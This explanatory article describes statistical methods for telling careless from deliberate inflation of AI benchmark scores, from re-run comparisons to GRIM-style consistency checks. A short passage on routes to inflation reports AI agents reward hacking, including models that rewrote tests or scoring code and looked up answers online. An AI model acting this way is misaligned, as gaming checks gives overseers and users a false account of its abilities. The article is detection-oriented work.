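# Telling Careless from Deliberate Inflation of AI Benchmark Scores with Forensic Statistics

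## What benchmark inflation is and what separates error from deceit

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a scoring rule. Developers and researchers use benchmarks to compare AI models. When a company releases a model, it usually publishes the model's scores beside those of rival models, and customers and investors read them as a measure of what the model can do. Benchmark inflation occurs when a published score is higher than the model would get under the conditions the publisher states or implies. It can come from an honest mistake, carelessness or a plan to mislead, and the published score may be the same in each case.

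Psychologists and medical researchers, who have faced a similar problem, have developed statistical methods for detecting invented data and p-hacking (trying several analyses or measurements and reporting the one that gives the desired result). Whether those methods can separate careless AI developers from dishonest ones depends first on how a benchmark score is produced.

### How a score comes about

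SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark of 500 items, is a good example because its makers have described it in detail. Each item gives the model a real bug report from one of 12 open-source projects, along with the project's code from before programmers fixed the bug, and the model has to write a fix. A harness, the software that gives the model the items, collects its answers and grades them, then runs two sets of hidden tests. One set fails on the old code and passes once the bug is fixed, and the other checks that nothing else has broken. An item counts as solved only if every test passes, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

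A benchmark score is the percentage of items solved, usually averaged over several runs of the whole set. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes this method for Terminal-Bench, where a model carries out tasks by typing commands at a computer terminal. Averaging matters because a model can answer differently each time. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 transcripts (step-by-step records of what an AI agent did during a task) on SWE-bench Verified. The score from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. On 500 items, that is 11 to 30 solved problems, with no change in the model.

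The choice of harness can change a score far more than chance variation between runs. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, the foundation's benchmark of games, under two harnesses. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one from OpenAI that preserves the model's reasoning between requests. Both scores are correct, but people, including TNW in its own earlier coverage, misleadingly compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored on the standard harness.

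Companies have strong reasons to want higher scores. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that topping a leaderboard can bring in customers and help with hiring. Anthropic writes in *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* that scores increasingly inform decisions about which models to deploy. Companies also choose which tests to show. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) counted 231 benchmarks across 139 model releases from 2025 and found that 63.2% of them appeared in only one company's announcements. They conclude that the highlighted scores serve market positioning more than scientific comparison.

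### Routes to an inflated score

A score can end up too high in at least seven ways:

- A harness bug marks wrong answers as right, or shows the model something it should not see.
- Favourable settings give the model more time, computing power or attempts than a reader would assume.
- In best-of-N selection, a developer tests N versions or runs and publishes only the highest score.
- Contamination puts benchmark items, or close copies of them, into the model's training data.
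- An AI agent finds a loophole and passes a task without the ability that the task's authors wanted to measure, which researchers call reward hacking.
- A company publishes the score of a different model from the one it releases.
- Someone invents the numbers.

Choices about how to test a model and which results to report often change its score by more than the gap between rival models. When Anthropic ran one model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and changed only the computing resources, the score moved by 6 points. *Large Language Models* (2026) cites a mathematics test on which DeepSeek-R1-Zero rose from 77.9% to 86.7% when its developers took a majority vote over many sampled answers. On Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's votes, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) simulated a developer who privately tests ten variants and submits the best, and the top score rose by about 100 points.

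Some of these routes need no human decision. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists four ways for contamination to happen. Benchmark files can be scraped from the web along with other pages, blog posts and worked solutions can include the items, question-and-answer sets for later training can contain similar material, and someone can add test items on purpose. Only the last is deliberate. Accidental contamination also seems to be common. When OpenAI probed three models, one each from itself, Anthropic and Google, all three could reproduce the original human-written fix or exact details of the problem text for some SWE-bench Verified items. Finding contamination in a model is therefore weak evidence of deceit by its developer. When an agent exploits a loophole, the model also does so itself. The US standards agency NIST describes models that rewrote the tests or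 the scoring code, and others that looked up the answers online. Whether the people involved were careless or deceitful then depends on whether they read the transcripts and what they did next.

Other practices are hard to do by accident, such as rewording a benchmark's items and training on the rewordings, or obtaining a private answer key. A team that runs three harnesses and publishes only the best result knows about the other two. Prompt tuning is more ambiguous, since a developer who keeps rewriting the instructions until the score rises may sincerely believe that the early versions were clumsy. Weak baselines can also be innocent, because a team naturally spends more effort tuning its own model than a competitor's.

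Published cases tend to fall between clear error and clear deceit. Chan's July 2024 essay *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* examines OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o. The company reported a score of 88.7% on a general-knowledge benchmark, using a prompt that had the model reason step by step, and compared it with the scores of rivals that had no such prompt. Under the rivals' conditions, GPT-4o scored 87.2%. The caption mentioned GPT-4o's special prompt but obscured the fact that the rivals had gone without one. Chan thinks that exaggerated claims are not necessarily deliberate and that outright fraud is rare. A harsher accusation came in 2025, when reports alleged that Meta had boosted the scores of its Llama 4 model by publishing results from an internal version. Meta denied it, but Forlini reports that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later said the company had "fudged" the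 results.

### From honest error to intention

Words like "fudged" blur distinctions that an investigator needs, and US health research has had to draw them carefully. The Office of Research Integrity, part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), oversees misconduct cases in biomedical and behavioural research that the US Public Health Service funds. HHS's *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024) is the current version of its rule, 42 CFR Part 93, and institutions must apply it to allegations they receive on or after 1 January 2026. An AI company's launch post normally falls outside the rule, but the rule's definitions are useful for benchmark cases.

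Research misconduct under the rule means fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. A finding requires a significant departure from the accepted practices of the research community, proof by a preponderance of the evidence (that the charge is more likely true than not), and one of three states of mind, which the Office of Research Integrity's guidance *State of Mind* (May 2026) restates. Acting intentionally means acting "with the aim of carrying out the act", acting knowingly means acting "with awareness of the act", and acting recklessly means doing or reporting research "with indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification, or plagiarism".

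Honest error is not misconduct. The office proposed a definition of honest error but dropped it because most commenters thought it unnecessary. Negligence is not on the list either, and the guidance leaves little room to include it. A departure from accepted practice does not by itself show recklessness. A person who should have taken more care was reckless only if they knew of the risk in the particular circumstances.

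Suppose a benchmark has 500 items, a model solves 300 of them, and a faulty grader also passes 40 wrong answers. The true score is 60% and the published score is 68%. Any of the following histories could have led to the published score.

| State of mind | What happened | Among the rule's three states? |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | The team checked 20 answers by hand, and none of the 40 was among them (a chance of nearly one in five) | No |
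| Negligence | Nobody checked the grader, as a careful team would have, and nobody suspected a fault | No |
| Recklessness | An engineer warned that the grader was passing blank answers, and the manager read the warning and published anyway | Yes |
| Knowledge | The manager regraded the answers, saw 60% and published 68% | Yes |
| Intention | The manager asked for a grader that would pass blank answers | Yes |

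Strategic inflation covers both knowledge and intention: the people responsible knew that the score was too high, or set out to make it so.

Negligence and recklessness are the hardest to tell apart, and the legal definition of recklessness has changed. *Defining "recklessness" in research misconduct proceedings* (2023) describes university committees struggling with cases in which senior scientists had supervised bad work without doing it themselves. In the 2018 case of Christian Kreipke, an administrative law judge offered two tests for recklessness. Under the objective test, a scientist who included data without checking it would be reckless. The other test depended on what Kreipke knew about the disorder in the laboratory. HHS later proposed to define recklessness as acting "without proper caution despite a known risk", but the National Law Review points out that the final rule replaced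 the lack of caution with "indifference". Failing the objective test would no longer be enough on its own. The National Science Foundation's inspector general uses a broader definition that includes people who took a risk without fully realising it. A benchmark team that never thought to check its grader might be reckless by that standard but negligent by the HHS one.

Two complications follow for AI companies. First, the work is divided. At OpenAI, according to Forlini, separate research teams calculate the scores and a central team publishes them, so the person who publishes a figure may know much less than the person who produced it. Second, developers may know what they did without knowing that it misleads. A developer who tests ten versions and publishes the best knows that there were ten, but may regard this as normal practice in the industry. The HHS rule excludes differences of opinion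 as well as honest error, and a developer could easily raise that defence where accepted practice is itself in dispute.

### What forensic statistics can reach

Forensic statistics uses statistical tests to judge whether published numbers were produced the way their authors describe. One family of tests looks for p-hacking. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no real effect, and researchers by convention call a result significant when it is below 0.05. *Are Controversies in Statistics Relevant for Responsible AI/ML?* (Mayo, 2025) explains that a researcher who checks the data after 10 trials, then 20, then 30, and stops at the first significant result will eventually get one even if there is no real effect. Across many studies, habits like this can leave a suspicious number of p-values just under 0.05. The other family looks for invented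 data, which can be detected because people are bad at imitating chance. They spread numbers too evenly, repeat themselves, or report averages that no set of whole-number answers could produce.

Scholars disagree about how well the first idea carries over to AI. At the talk that Mayo's essay records, the philosopher Ben Jantzen argued that benchmark competitions create opportunities much like p-hacking. The computer scientist Ben Recht was less worried. Recht's formal analysis implies that contestants can climb a leaderboard without building a better model, but Recht does not see this happening in practice. Mayo was not convinced that competing on benchmarks is like p-hacking.

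There is a deeper limit, which applies to both families of tests. The numbers depend on the procedure that produced them, and someone careless and someone deceitful can run the same procedure. In symbols, for any set of published numbers,

P(numbers | deceit) = Σ P(numbers | procedure) × P(procedure | deceit),

where the sum runs over all the procedures that could have produced them. The same equation holds with "carelessness" in place of "deceit", and the first factor does not change. Investigators compare two explanations with a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one than under the other. If both kinds of people always ran the same procedure, the ratio would be exactly 1 and the numbers would have no bearing on motive.

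Information about motive can come only from the second factor, that is, from differences in what careless and deceitful teams tend to do. Suppose that 60% of deceitful teams use undisclosed best-of-N selection and 20% of careless ones do. Proof that a team did so would then triple the odds of deceit relative to carelessness. More proof of the same thing would not raise the odds further. Some selection also leaves no trace in the published numbers.

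OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Forlini compared archived copies of the announcement and found that several scores had changed within hours. Astra's hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, went from 4.2% to 2%. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, said that companies can rerun tests under different conditions very quickly and that better numbers help their marketing. Vincent Sunn Chen of the AI company Snorkel AI was not surprised by the changes, since settings still shift in the last days before a launch. OpenAI said that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points and that it had made fixes to give its best estimate. Some of the other changes raised the scores of Anthropic's models.

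Reuel and Hardy also noticed that OpenAI's technical documentation omitted the number of items in the hallucination test, so outsiders cannot check whether noise explains the gap. If the two runs were independent and the test had 200 items, chance alone would produce a gap of 2.2 points or more about one time in five. With 1,000 items, this would happen about one time in two hundred. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell in the same revision, from 12.2% to 9.4%, which suggests a change in the grader or the settings more than a lucky run. OpenAI has since restored both original figures.

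## Re-running the benchmark to see whether the score is inflated

The argument over Astra's hallucination rate depended on whether chance could explain a gap of a few points. Any investigation of a suspicious score starts with the same question. Someone other than the developer reruns the model on the same benchmark, and the investigator checks whether the published score is higher by more than chance or honest differences in method could explain. If it isn't, there is no inflation to investigate.

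Independent scores are scarce. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results and found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had scores from only one party. *The novelty exposed* (2026) reviewed 40 technical reports on open-weight models (models that anyone can download) and found that eight included any third-party evaluation. Investigators will usually have to re-run the benchmark themselves, and they need to know beforehand how many runs it will take.

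### How large a gap chance can produce

If a model answers a fraction p of n items correctly, the standard error of its score is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n).

The standard error is roughly how far the score would move if someone repeated the test with n new items of the same kind. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting it beside every score. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard multiple-choice science questions, a model that scores 70% has a standard error of 3.3 points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 6.4 points, either side of the score. The formula assumes that the items are independent. When several items concern the same passage of text, it makes the standard error too small, by a factor of three in Miller's calculation for the reading benchmark DROP.

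Two kinds of luck go into this error. A different set of 198 questions might have been easier or harder, and the model itself might solve a given question on seven attempts out of ten. If pᵢ is the model's chance of solving item i, the variance splits as

p(1 − p) = variance of the pᵢ + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

The first term comes from the choice of items and the second from run-to-run randomness. When the developer and the investigator use the same items, an unusually easy set helps both of them equally, so the first term cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The second does not cancel, because each party drew its own answers. If the developer averaged a runs and the investigator b runs,

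SE of the gap = √( average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / n × (1/a + 1/b) ).

A re-run must use the same items as the original test, so that differences in item difficulty cancel out when the two scores are compared. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified items because of infrastructure problems. Anyone checking those scores should use the same 477.

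Measuring the run-to-run term takes many repeated runs, but it can be estimated without them. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that current models nearly always solve some items and nearly always fail others, with fewer in between. A Beta distribution with parameters p and 1 − p describes this spread well. Under this distribution the two terms are equal, so the run-to-run term is about p(1 − p)/2. This estimate fits the repeated runs by Bjarnason and colleagues tolerably well. It gives a standard deviation of about 1.2 to 1.5 points for an agent's score on 500 items, and they measured 0.7 to 1.8. Setting the model's temperature (the control on how randomly it picks words) to zero did not eliminate the variation.

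A test that flags gaps beyond 1.96 standard errors has an 80% chance of catching inflation of about 2.8 standard errors. For a model scoring near 70% on GPQA Diamond, that is 9.1 points if the developer and the checker each run the benchmark once, and 2.3 points if each runs it 16 times. If the developer ran it only once, the figure is still about 6.5 points after a thousand re-runs, because re-running doesn't remove the chance error in the published score. Detecting inflation is harder on agent benchmarks because they are expensive to repeat. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point difference on SWE-bench Verified takes about nine runs per agent, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36.

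### Epoch AI's comparison on GPQA Diamond

Epoch AI ran GPQA Diamond on models released between 2023 and 2025 and compared its scores with the developers' own. It used the best model it had tested from each developer. Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch used one from a third-party evaluator that the company endorsed. For each model, Epoch divided the gap between the two scores by the standard error of its own score to get z. The gap is statistically significant (p < 0.05) if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

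| Model | Reported score | Epoch's score | Gap | Epoch's SE | z | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 | −0.06 | 0.95 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
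| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 | 0.15 | 0.88 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 | −1.00 | 0.32 |

No gap between the re-run and reported scores was significant, and Epoch concluded that systematic over-estimation is rare. Llama 4 Maverick also passed, although LeCun later said that Meta had "fudged" the Llama 4 results.

Passing this test is only weak evidence that a score isn't inflated. Given Epoch's standard errors, the smallest inflation the test could reliably detect was 5.6 points for Grok 4 and 9.0 points for Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek R1. Epoch reports no evidence that developers used majority voting. The test would probably have detected majority voting if it had added 8.8 points, as it did for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, but for most of the models the test would more often than not have missed a gain half that size.

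Pooling the models gives more power. Without Mistral, whose score came from outside the company, the seven gaps average +1.1 points. If the errors are independent, the standard error of that average is 1.0 (the square root of the summed squares of Epoch's standard errors, divided by seven), so z is about 1.1 and p is 0.26. Six of the seven gaps favour the developer. If either direction were equally likely, the probability of six or more positive gaps would be 8/128, or 0.06. That is suggestive, but a sign test on seven models can give p below 0.05 only if all seven gaps have the same sign.

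Epoch's test is conservative in one respect, because its standard error includes variation from the choice of questions even though both parties used the same ones. It is less conservative in another, because it includes run-to-run noise in only one of the two scores. A recalculation should drop the question-choice term and include run-to-run noise in both scores.

The recalculation below uses Wang's rule for run-to-run noise. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond, but its standard errors for Claude Opus 4.1, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are what a single run would give, so the calculation assumes one run for those three and 16 for the others. Wang's rule probably overstates the noise slightly here, since it attributes 50% of the variance to run-to-run noise, while Epoch's standard errors for the averaged models imply between 30% and 45%. The number of runs behind each developer's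 score is unknown, so the table gives results for two possible values. Each figure is the smallest inflation, in percentage points, that the test would catch 80% of the time.

| Model | Epoch's test | Same items, developer ran once | Same items, developer averaged 16 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 9.0 | 8.8 | 6.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 6.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.8 | 6.8 | 2.3 |
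| Grok 4 | 5.6 | 4.9 | 1.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.3 | 7.1 | 5.2 |
| Qwen 3 | 7.6 | 6.6 | 2.3 |
| Average of the seven | 2.9 | 2.7 | 1.6 |

If the developers ran the benchmark once, little changes. Llama 4 Maverick has the largest z, at 1.15, and the pooled gap has a p-value of 0.23. If they averaged 16 runs, Llama 4 Maverick's 2.8-point gap is 3.4 standard errors, which chance alone would produce less than once in a thousand comparisons. The pooled gap then has a p-value of 0.05, and no other model's gap is significant on its own. Whether luck could easily explain the 2.8 points therefore depends on the number of runs, which developers seldom publish. An investigator should ask for it before anything else.

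### Broader comparisons find larger gaps

Epoch AI's table covers one benchmark and one model per developer. It omits the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for which Anthropic claimed 65% on GPQA Diamond. Epoch measured 55% over 16 runs, with a standard error of 3 points, so the 10-point gap is more than three standard errors. Epoch attributed the gap to different evaluation settings but could not identify which ones, because benchmark administrators often don't report the prompt and temperature.

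*Close, But How Close?* (2026), a newer and much wider comparison from a research fellowship, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR), matched 194 pairs of self-reported and third-party scores across 15 benchmarks. The developers' scores were higher by 5.0 points on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.5 to 6.6. Donahue's *About This Project* (2026) reports that the excess was about the same for American and Chinese developers. If the pairs are independent, that interval implies that the gaps have a standard deviation of about 11 points, so a gap of ten points would be fairly common.

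The average gap is well beyond chance, but the matching behind it is rough. SPAR's *How We Built This* reports an audit that found 27 methodological issues, including a bias towards reasoning models in choosing which variant to compare. Where developers had not documented their settings, a language model judged whether the two methods matched. The same page presents a GPQA Diamond pair with a gap of 0.2 points as typical of the average, although the average is 5.0 points. The average is better evidence that outsiders usually get lower scores than it is of how much developers inflate theirs.

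Reuel and colleagues also found that where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. The 5% threshold ignores chance variation, so some of these gaps will be noise. Gaps of this size are common enough that finding one is no reason by itself to suspect anyone.

### Ruling out the innocent causes

Outside evaluators also make mistakes, most of which lower the score. Requests that time out, answers that are cut off and replies that the grader cannot read usually count as wrong. An honest developer who knows its own system will therefore tend to score higher than an honest outsider. To check whether this explains a gap, the investigator has to copy the developer's conditions one at a time and see which of them closes it. Developers make this difficult by leaving out the settings they used. Among 180 pairs with both a developer's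 score and an outsider's, Reuel and colleagues found that the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings needed for a re-run, such as temperature and the limit on answer length. Outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of them. Because these omissions are so common, an investigator can infer little from them about any particular developer.

The harness is the first thing to check. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) note in *Every Eval Ever* that Meta's early LLaMA 65B model scored 63.7 on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU under one harness and 48.8 under another. Agents' scores also depend heavily on the scaffold, the part of the harness that gives the model its tools and instructions. Epoch AI reports that changing the scaffold on SWE-bench Verified changed GPT-5's score by up to 11% and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, by up to 15%. Grading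 can also lower a score. In Epoch's runs, Yi-34B-Chat got 15% on GPQA Diamond, below the 25% expected from guessing, because answers in the wrong format got no credit.

An investigator can save the model's answers and score them with their own grader and the developer's. Any difference in the scores must then come from the grading. If the developer's harness is public, the next step is to run the whole benchmark in it. Otherwise, the investigator can ask the developer for its item-by-item results and check whether they differ from the investigator's own on a few unusual items or throughout the benchmark.

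The prompt matters less on simple question-and-answer tests, at least for recent models. Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond and got averages from 74% to 80%, a difference that was not statistically significant on 198 questions. The investigator should run several reasonable prompts, including the developer's if it is known, and report all the results, because choosing only the prompt that reproduces the published score would be best-of-N selection.

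The sampling budget covers how long a model may think, how long its answer may be and how many attempts it gets. The larger gpt-oss model needs more than 32,000 tokens (word fragments) to reach its full score on GPQA Diamond, and some of the services that host it impose lower limits. Counting the answers that hit the limit, and re-running those with a higher one, will show whether the limit reduced the re-run's score. Extra attempts can raise a score far more. When Bjarnason and colleagues counted an item as solved if any of five attempts succeeded, the score of one agent, DeepSWE-preview, rose from 34.4% to 52.9%. An investigator with ten runs of every item can do the same calculation for two, three or five attempts. The result is the most that retries could have added, since a developer would normally have to choose among the attempts without seeing the hidden tests. If only several attempts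 per item can reproduce the published score, the next question is whether the developer disclosed them.

The same model can behave differently depending on how the investigator reaches it. Epoch ran GPQA Diamond on several open-weight models through different hosting companies, and each model's score varied by host. Some hosts returned empty or truncated answers. The reasoning-effort setting did not reach Amazon Bedrock through the intermediary OpenRouter, so gpt-oss performed the same at all three levels. The Chinese developer MiniMax reports a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a customer-service benchmark, between its own programming interface and the standard one. These problems are worst for new models, whose launch scores are the ones that attract suspicion.

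A re-run should use the developer's own service, record the exact model identifier and the date, and have no remaining technical errors before the investigator computes a score. Repeating it a few weeks later will reveal bugs in the first run that the hosts have since fixed. If the model is open-weight, the investigator can also run the released files directly. If the developer tested a version other than the one released, the mismatch counts as an innocent explanation only if the announcement made it clear.

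A re-run can also give a different score because the benchmark has changed. Terminal-Bench (2026) repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0 when it released version 2.1 in May. Nine relied on outside software that had changed since the tasks were built. Eight others gave too little time or computing power for at least one valid solution. Anthropic's Claude Code agent with Opus 4.6 gained 12.1% from the repairs, with no change in the model. Version 4.0 fixed 19 tasks and removed eight, two of them because solutions had become public. Terminal-Bench now numbers its versions so that a change in the first digit means re-running the tests, a change in the second means regrading saved answers, and a change in the third leaves old scores valid. For benchmarks without such a scheme, the investigator has to find out which copy of the items each party used, and when.

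Time limits and hardware matter mainly for agents. The 6-point effect that Anthropic found on Terminal-Bench 2.0 came in two stages. Between the recommended resources and three times that amount, failures caused by the infrastructure fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the success rate did not change significantly, because most of the tasks that crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limit raised the success rate by almost 4 more points, because agents could then install large software packages and run memory-hungry tests. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, at 1.54 points for five times the memory. Anthropic's researchers also noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, but did not measure this.

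Terminal-Bench 4.0 used the same approach to set its limits. Its maintainers ran the tasks with ample resources, chose a resource level that did not affect the scores, and gave every task eight hours. Leading models now rarely run out of time, though Claude Sonnet 5 still sometimes does. On a benchmark without this calibration, an investigator can run the model at the official limits and again with three times the resources. If the two scores agree but the published score is higher, the developer may have used far more generous hardware or longer time limits than the benchmark allows, and the investigator should ask for the configuration. Anthropic advises scepticism about any leaderboard difference below 3 points until the configurations are documented and matched.

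## Checking whether the published numbers are arithmetically possible

Re-running a benchmark takes money and access to the model, but some checks need only the published figures. A score is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions, so only certain scores are possible. On a 198-question benchmark, most percentages with one decimal place do not match any whole number of correct answers, even after rounding.

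*The GRIM test* (Brown and Heathers, 2016) presents a way to check whether the averages reported in psychology papers are arithmetically possible. GRIM stands for granularity-related inconsistency of means. In the paper's made-up opening example, 28 people rate a statement from 1 to 7, and the reported average is 5.19. The ratings must add up to a whole number. A total of 145 gives an average of 5.18 and 146 gives 5.21, so no set of answers gives 5.19.

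To apply the test to a benchmark, an investigator multiplies the score by the number of items, rounds to the nearest whole number, divides by the number of items again, and rounds to the published number of decimals. If the result differs from the published score, no single run over those items produced that score. The test gets weaker as the number of items grows. A percentage with one decimal place is a fraction with three decimal places, so once a benchmark has 1,000 items, the test can't rule out any score.

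### Eight scores on GPQA Diamond

GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, well under the limit. The table applies the test to the eight reported scores that Epoch AI compared with its own. The last column gives the smallest number of complete runs whose average would round to the reported score.

| Model | Reported score | Nearest scores from one run | Fewest runs that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 85.4 (169 right), 85.9 (170) | 3 |
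| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 74.7 (148), 75.3 (149) | 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.2 (141), 71.7 (142) | 2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 69.7 (138), 70.2 (139) | 4 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.4 (173), 87.9 (174) | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 86.4 (171) | 1 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 (140), 71.2 (141) | 4 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 | 48.5 (96), 49.0 (97) | 4 |

Of the eight scores, only 86.4 can come from a single run. Rounding down instead of to the nearest value does not make any of the other seven possible. The one pass is weak evidence about how Google tested its model, because an arbitrary figure would pass about one time in five. There are 199 possible counts of correct answers and 1,001 percentages with one decimal place, so eight arbitrary figures would typically produce one or two passes.

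The seven scores are not necessarily false, because the testers probably averaged several runs. Averaging m runs is like scoring 198 × m answers, so the possible scores lie 100/(198 × m) percentage points apart. With five runs, all but ten of the 1,001 values are possible, and with six or more, all of them are. Leaving out questions can also produce a score that is impossible in a single full run. If a harness lost six questions and the model got 134 of the other 192 right, a single run would give 69.8%. OpenAI, for example, has reported SWE-bench Verified scores based on 477 of the 500 items.

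A failed check is therefore a reason to ask the developer how many runs and items the number is based on, and then to test the answer. For example, a developer who said that 69.8 was the average of three full runs on GPQA Diamond would be wrong, whatever the reason for the error.

The table also narrows down the unknown number of runs behind Meta's score for Llama 4 Maverick, which was 2.8 points above Epoch AI's. If Meta averaged complete runs, it used at least four. With exactly four, the gap is 2.1 standard errors (p = 0.03) under the same estimate of run-to-run noise. But among seven developers, chance alone would produce at least one gap with a p-value that low about one time in five, and Meta may have used a different set of questions.

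On SWE-bench Verified, one item is worth 0.2 points, so a single run over all 500 items must give a score whose first decimal is even. A score such as 80.9% must be an average of several runs or come from fewer items. Investigators can rule out more scores by asking for two decimal places, or better still, for the number of correct answers. Sixteen runs of GPQA Diamond produce 3,168 answers, so about two thirds of two-decimal percentages are impossible even for an average over all sixteen.

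If a developer reports the spread between runs, *The GRIMMER test* (Anaya, 2016) provides a companion method for checking standard deviations. The scores from two runs of GPQA Diamond must differ by a whole number of questions, so their standard deviation can be 0.4, 0.7, 1.1 or 1.4 points, and so on. Some software uses a different formula, which gives 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 or 1.0. A developer who reports a standard deviation of 0.9 for two runs has made a mistake somewhere. Free software, such as the R package scrutiny, described in its *GRIM* article, can check long lists of scores.

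### Several figures from one set of counts

Benchmarks with yes-or-no answers, such as deciding whether a piece of code contains a vulnerability, often come with several scores. Every one of them depends on the same four counts. True positives (TP) and true negatives (TN) are the correct answers of each kind, and false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN) are the wrong ones. With P positive and N negative items,

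accuracy = (TP + TN) / (P + N)

sensitivity = TP / P

specificity = TN / N

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

If the numbers of positive and negative test examples (P and N) are known, the numbers of true positives and true negatives (TP and TN) determine the remaining counts and the scores calculated from them. Fazekas and Kovács (2023), in *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems*, search for whole-number values of TP and TN that reproduce every published score within rounding. If there are none, either the scores or the assumptions about the test set are wrong. The method doesn't rely on probability, so it produces no false alarms if the investigator has described the experiment correctly.

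The same researchers put the method into a free Python package, *mlscorecheck* (Kovács and Fazekas, 2023). They illustrate it with a test set of 100 positive and 1,000 negative items. A model with 81 true positives and 850 true negatives has an accuracy of 0.8464, a sensitivity of 0.81, a specificity of 0.85 and an F1 of 0.4894.

Suppose that a developer reported an accuracy of 0.8473 and left the sensitivity and F1 unchanged. The new accuracy passes the granularity test, since 932 right out of 1,100 gives 0.8473. But a sensitivity of 0.81 means 81 true positives, which leaves 851 true negatives and 149 false positives. F1 would then be 162/330, or 0.4909, so the published 0.4894 is impossible given the other two figures, even though each of the three is possible alone.

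A reader can do one version of this check by eye. Accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by the number of positive and negative items, so it can never be higher than both.

Averages make the check harder. Researchers with little data often split it into parts, called folds, test on each in turn and average the results. The average of the fold scores can differ slightly from the score of the pooled answers, and papers often don't say which one they report. Fazekas and Kovács check the reported numbers against both, and where a paper doesn't describe the folds, they try every possible division. The same ambiguity arises when a benchmark has several subjects of unequal size and a developer reports "the average".

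They tried the method on three areas of medical AI. The first was software that traces blood vessels in photographs of the retina. Each photograph is a round image in a rectangular frame, and about 30% of the pixels lie outside the circle, where software can easily tell that there is no vessel. Some teams counted those pixels, which raised their accuracy. In 100 papers that used the same test images, about 30% of the scores were impossible whether or not those pixels were counted, and each of the rest fitted exactly one way of counting. Researchers had been ranking vessel-tracing methods by scores that were not properly comparable, much as people compared ARC-AGI-3 scores from two different harnesses.

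In the second case, a paper on predicting premature birth reported an accuracy of 94.47%, a sensitivity of 91.39% and a specificity of 97.33% on a dataset with 38 positive and 262 negative cases. None of the 918 ways of dividing the cases into five folds could produce those figures. They became possible with 244 positive cases, the number the team had after adding synthetic cases modelled on the real 38. The team had apparently created the synthetic cases before splitting the data, so the test data included cases closely related to those used in training. An earlier group had reached the same conclusion about 11 papers by the laborious method of reimplementing them all.

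The third area was skin lesion classification, where Fazekas and Kovács took the ten most cited papers from a survey. Seven gave enough detail to test. Two of these had no impossible sets of scores, and three had a few (one of 18, three of 27 and two of 32), which Fazekas and Kovács thought might be typing errors. In another, all 20 sets were impossible under every interpretation they tried. The last had four impossible sets out of eight because its authors had weighted the scores unusually, which they disclosed.

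### What an impossible number shows about intent

An impossible number proves that either the figure is wrong or the reader has misunderstood how it was produced, but it seldom shows more than that. Brown and Heathers looked at 260 psychology articles and found 71 with averages they could test. Of those, 36 had at least one impossible value, and 16 had many. They asked for the data behind the 21 most worrying articles and received enough to check nine.

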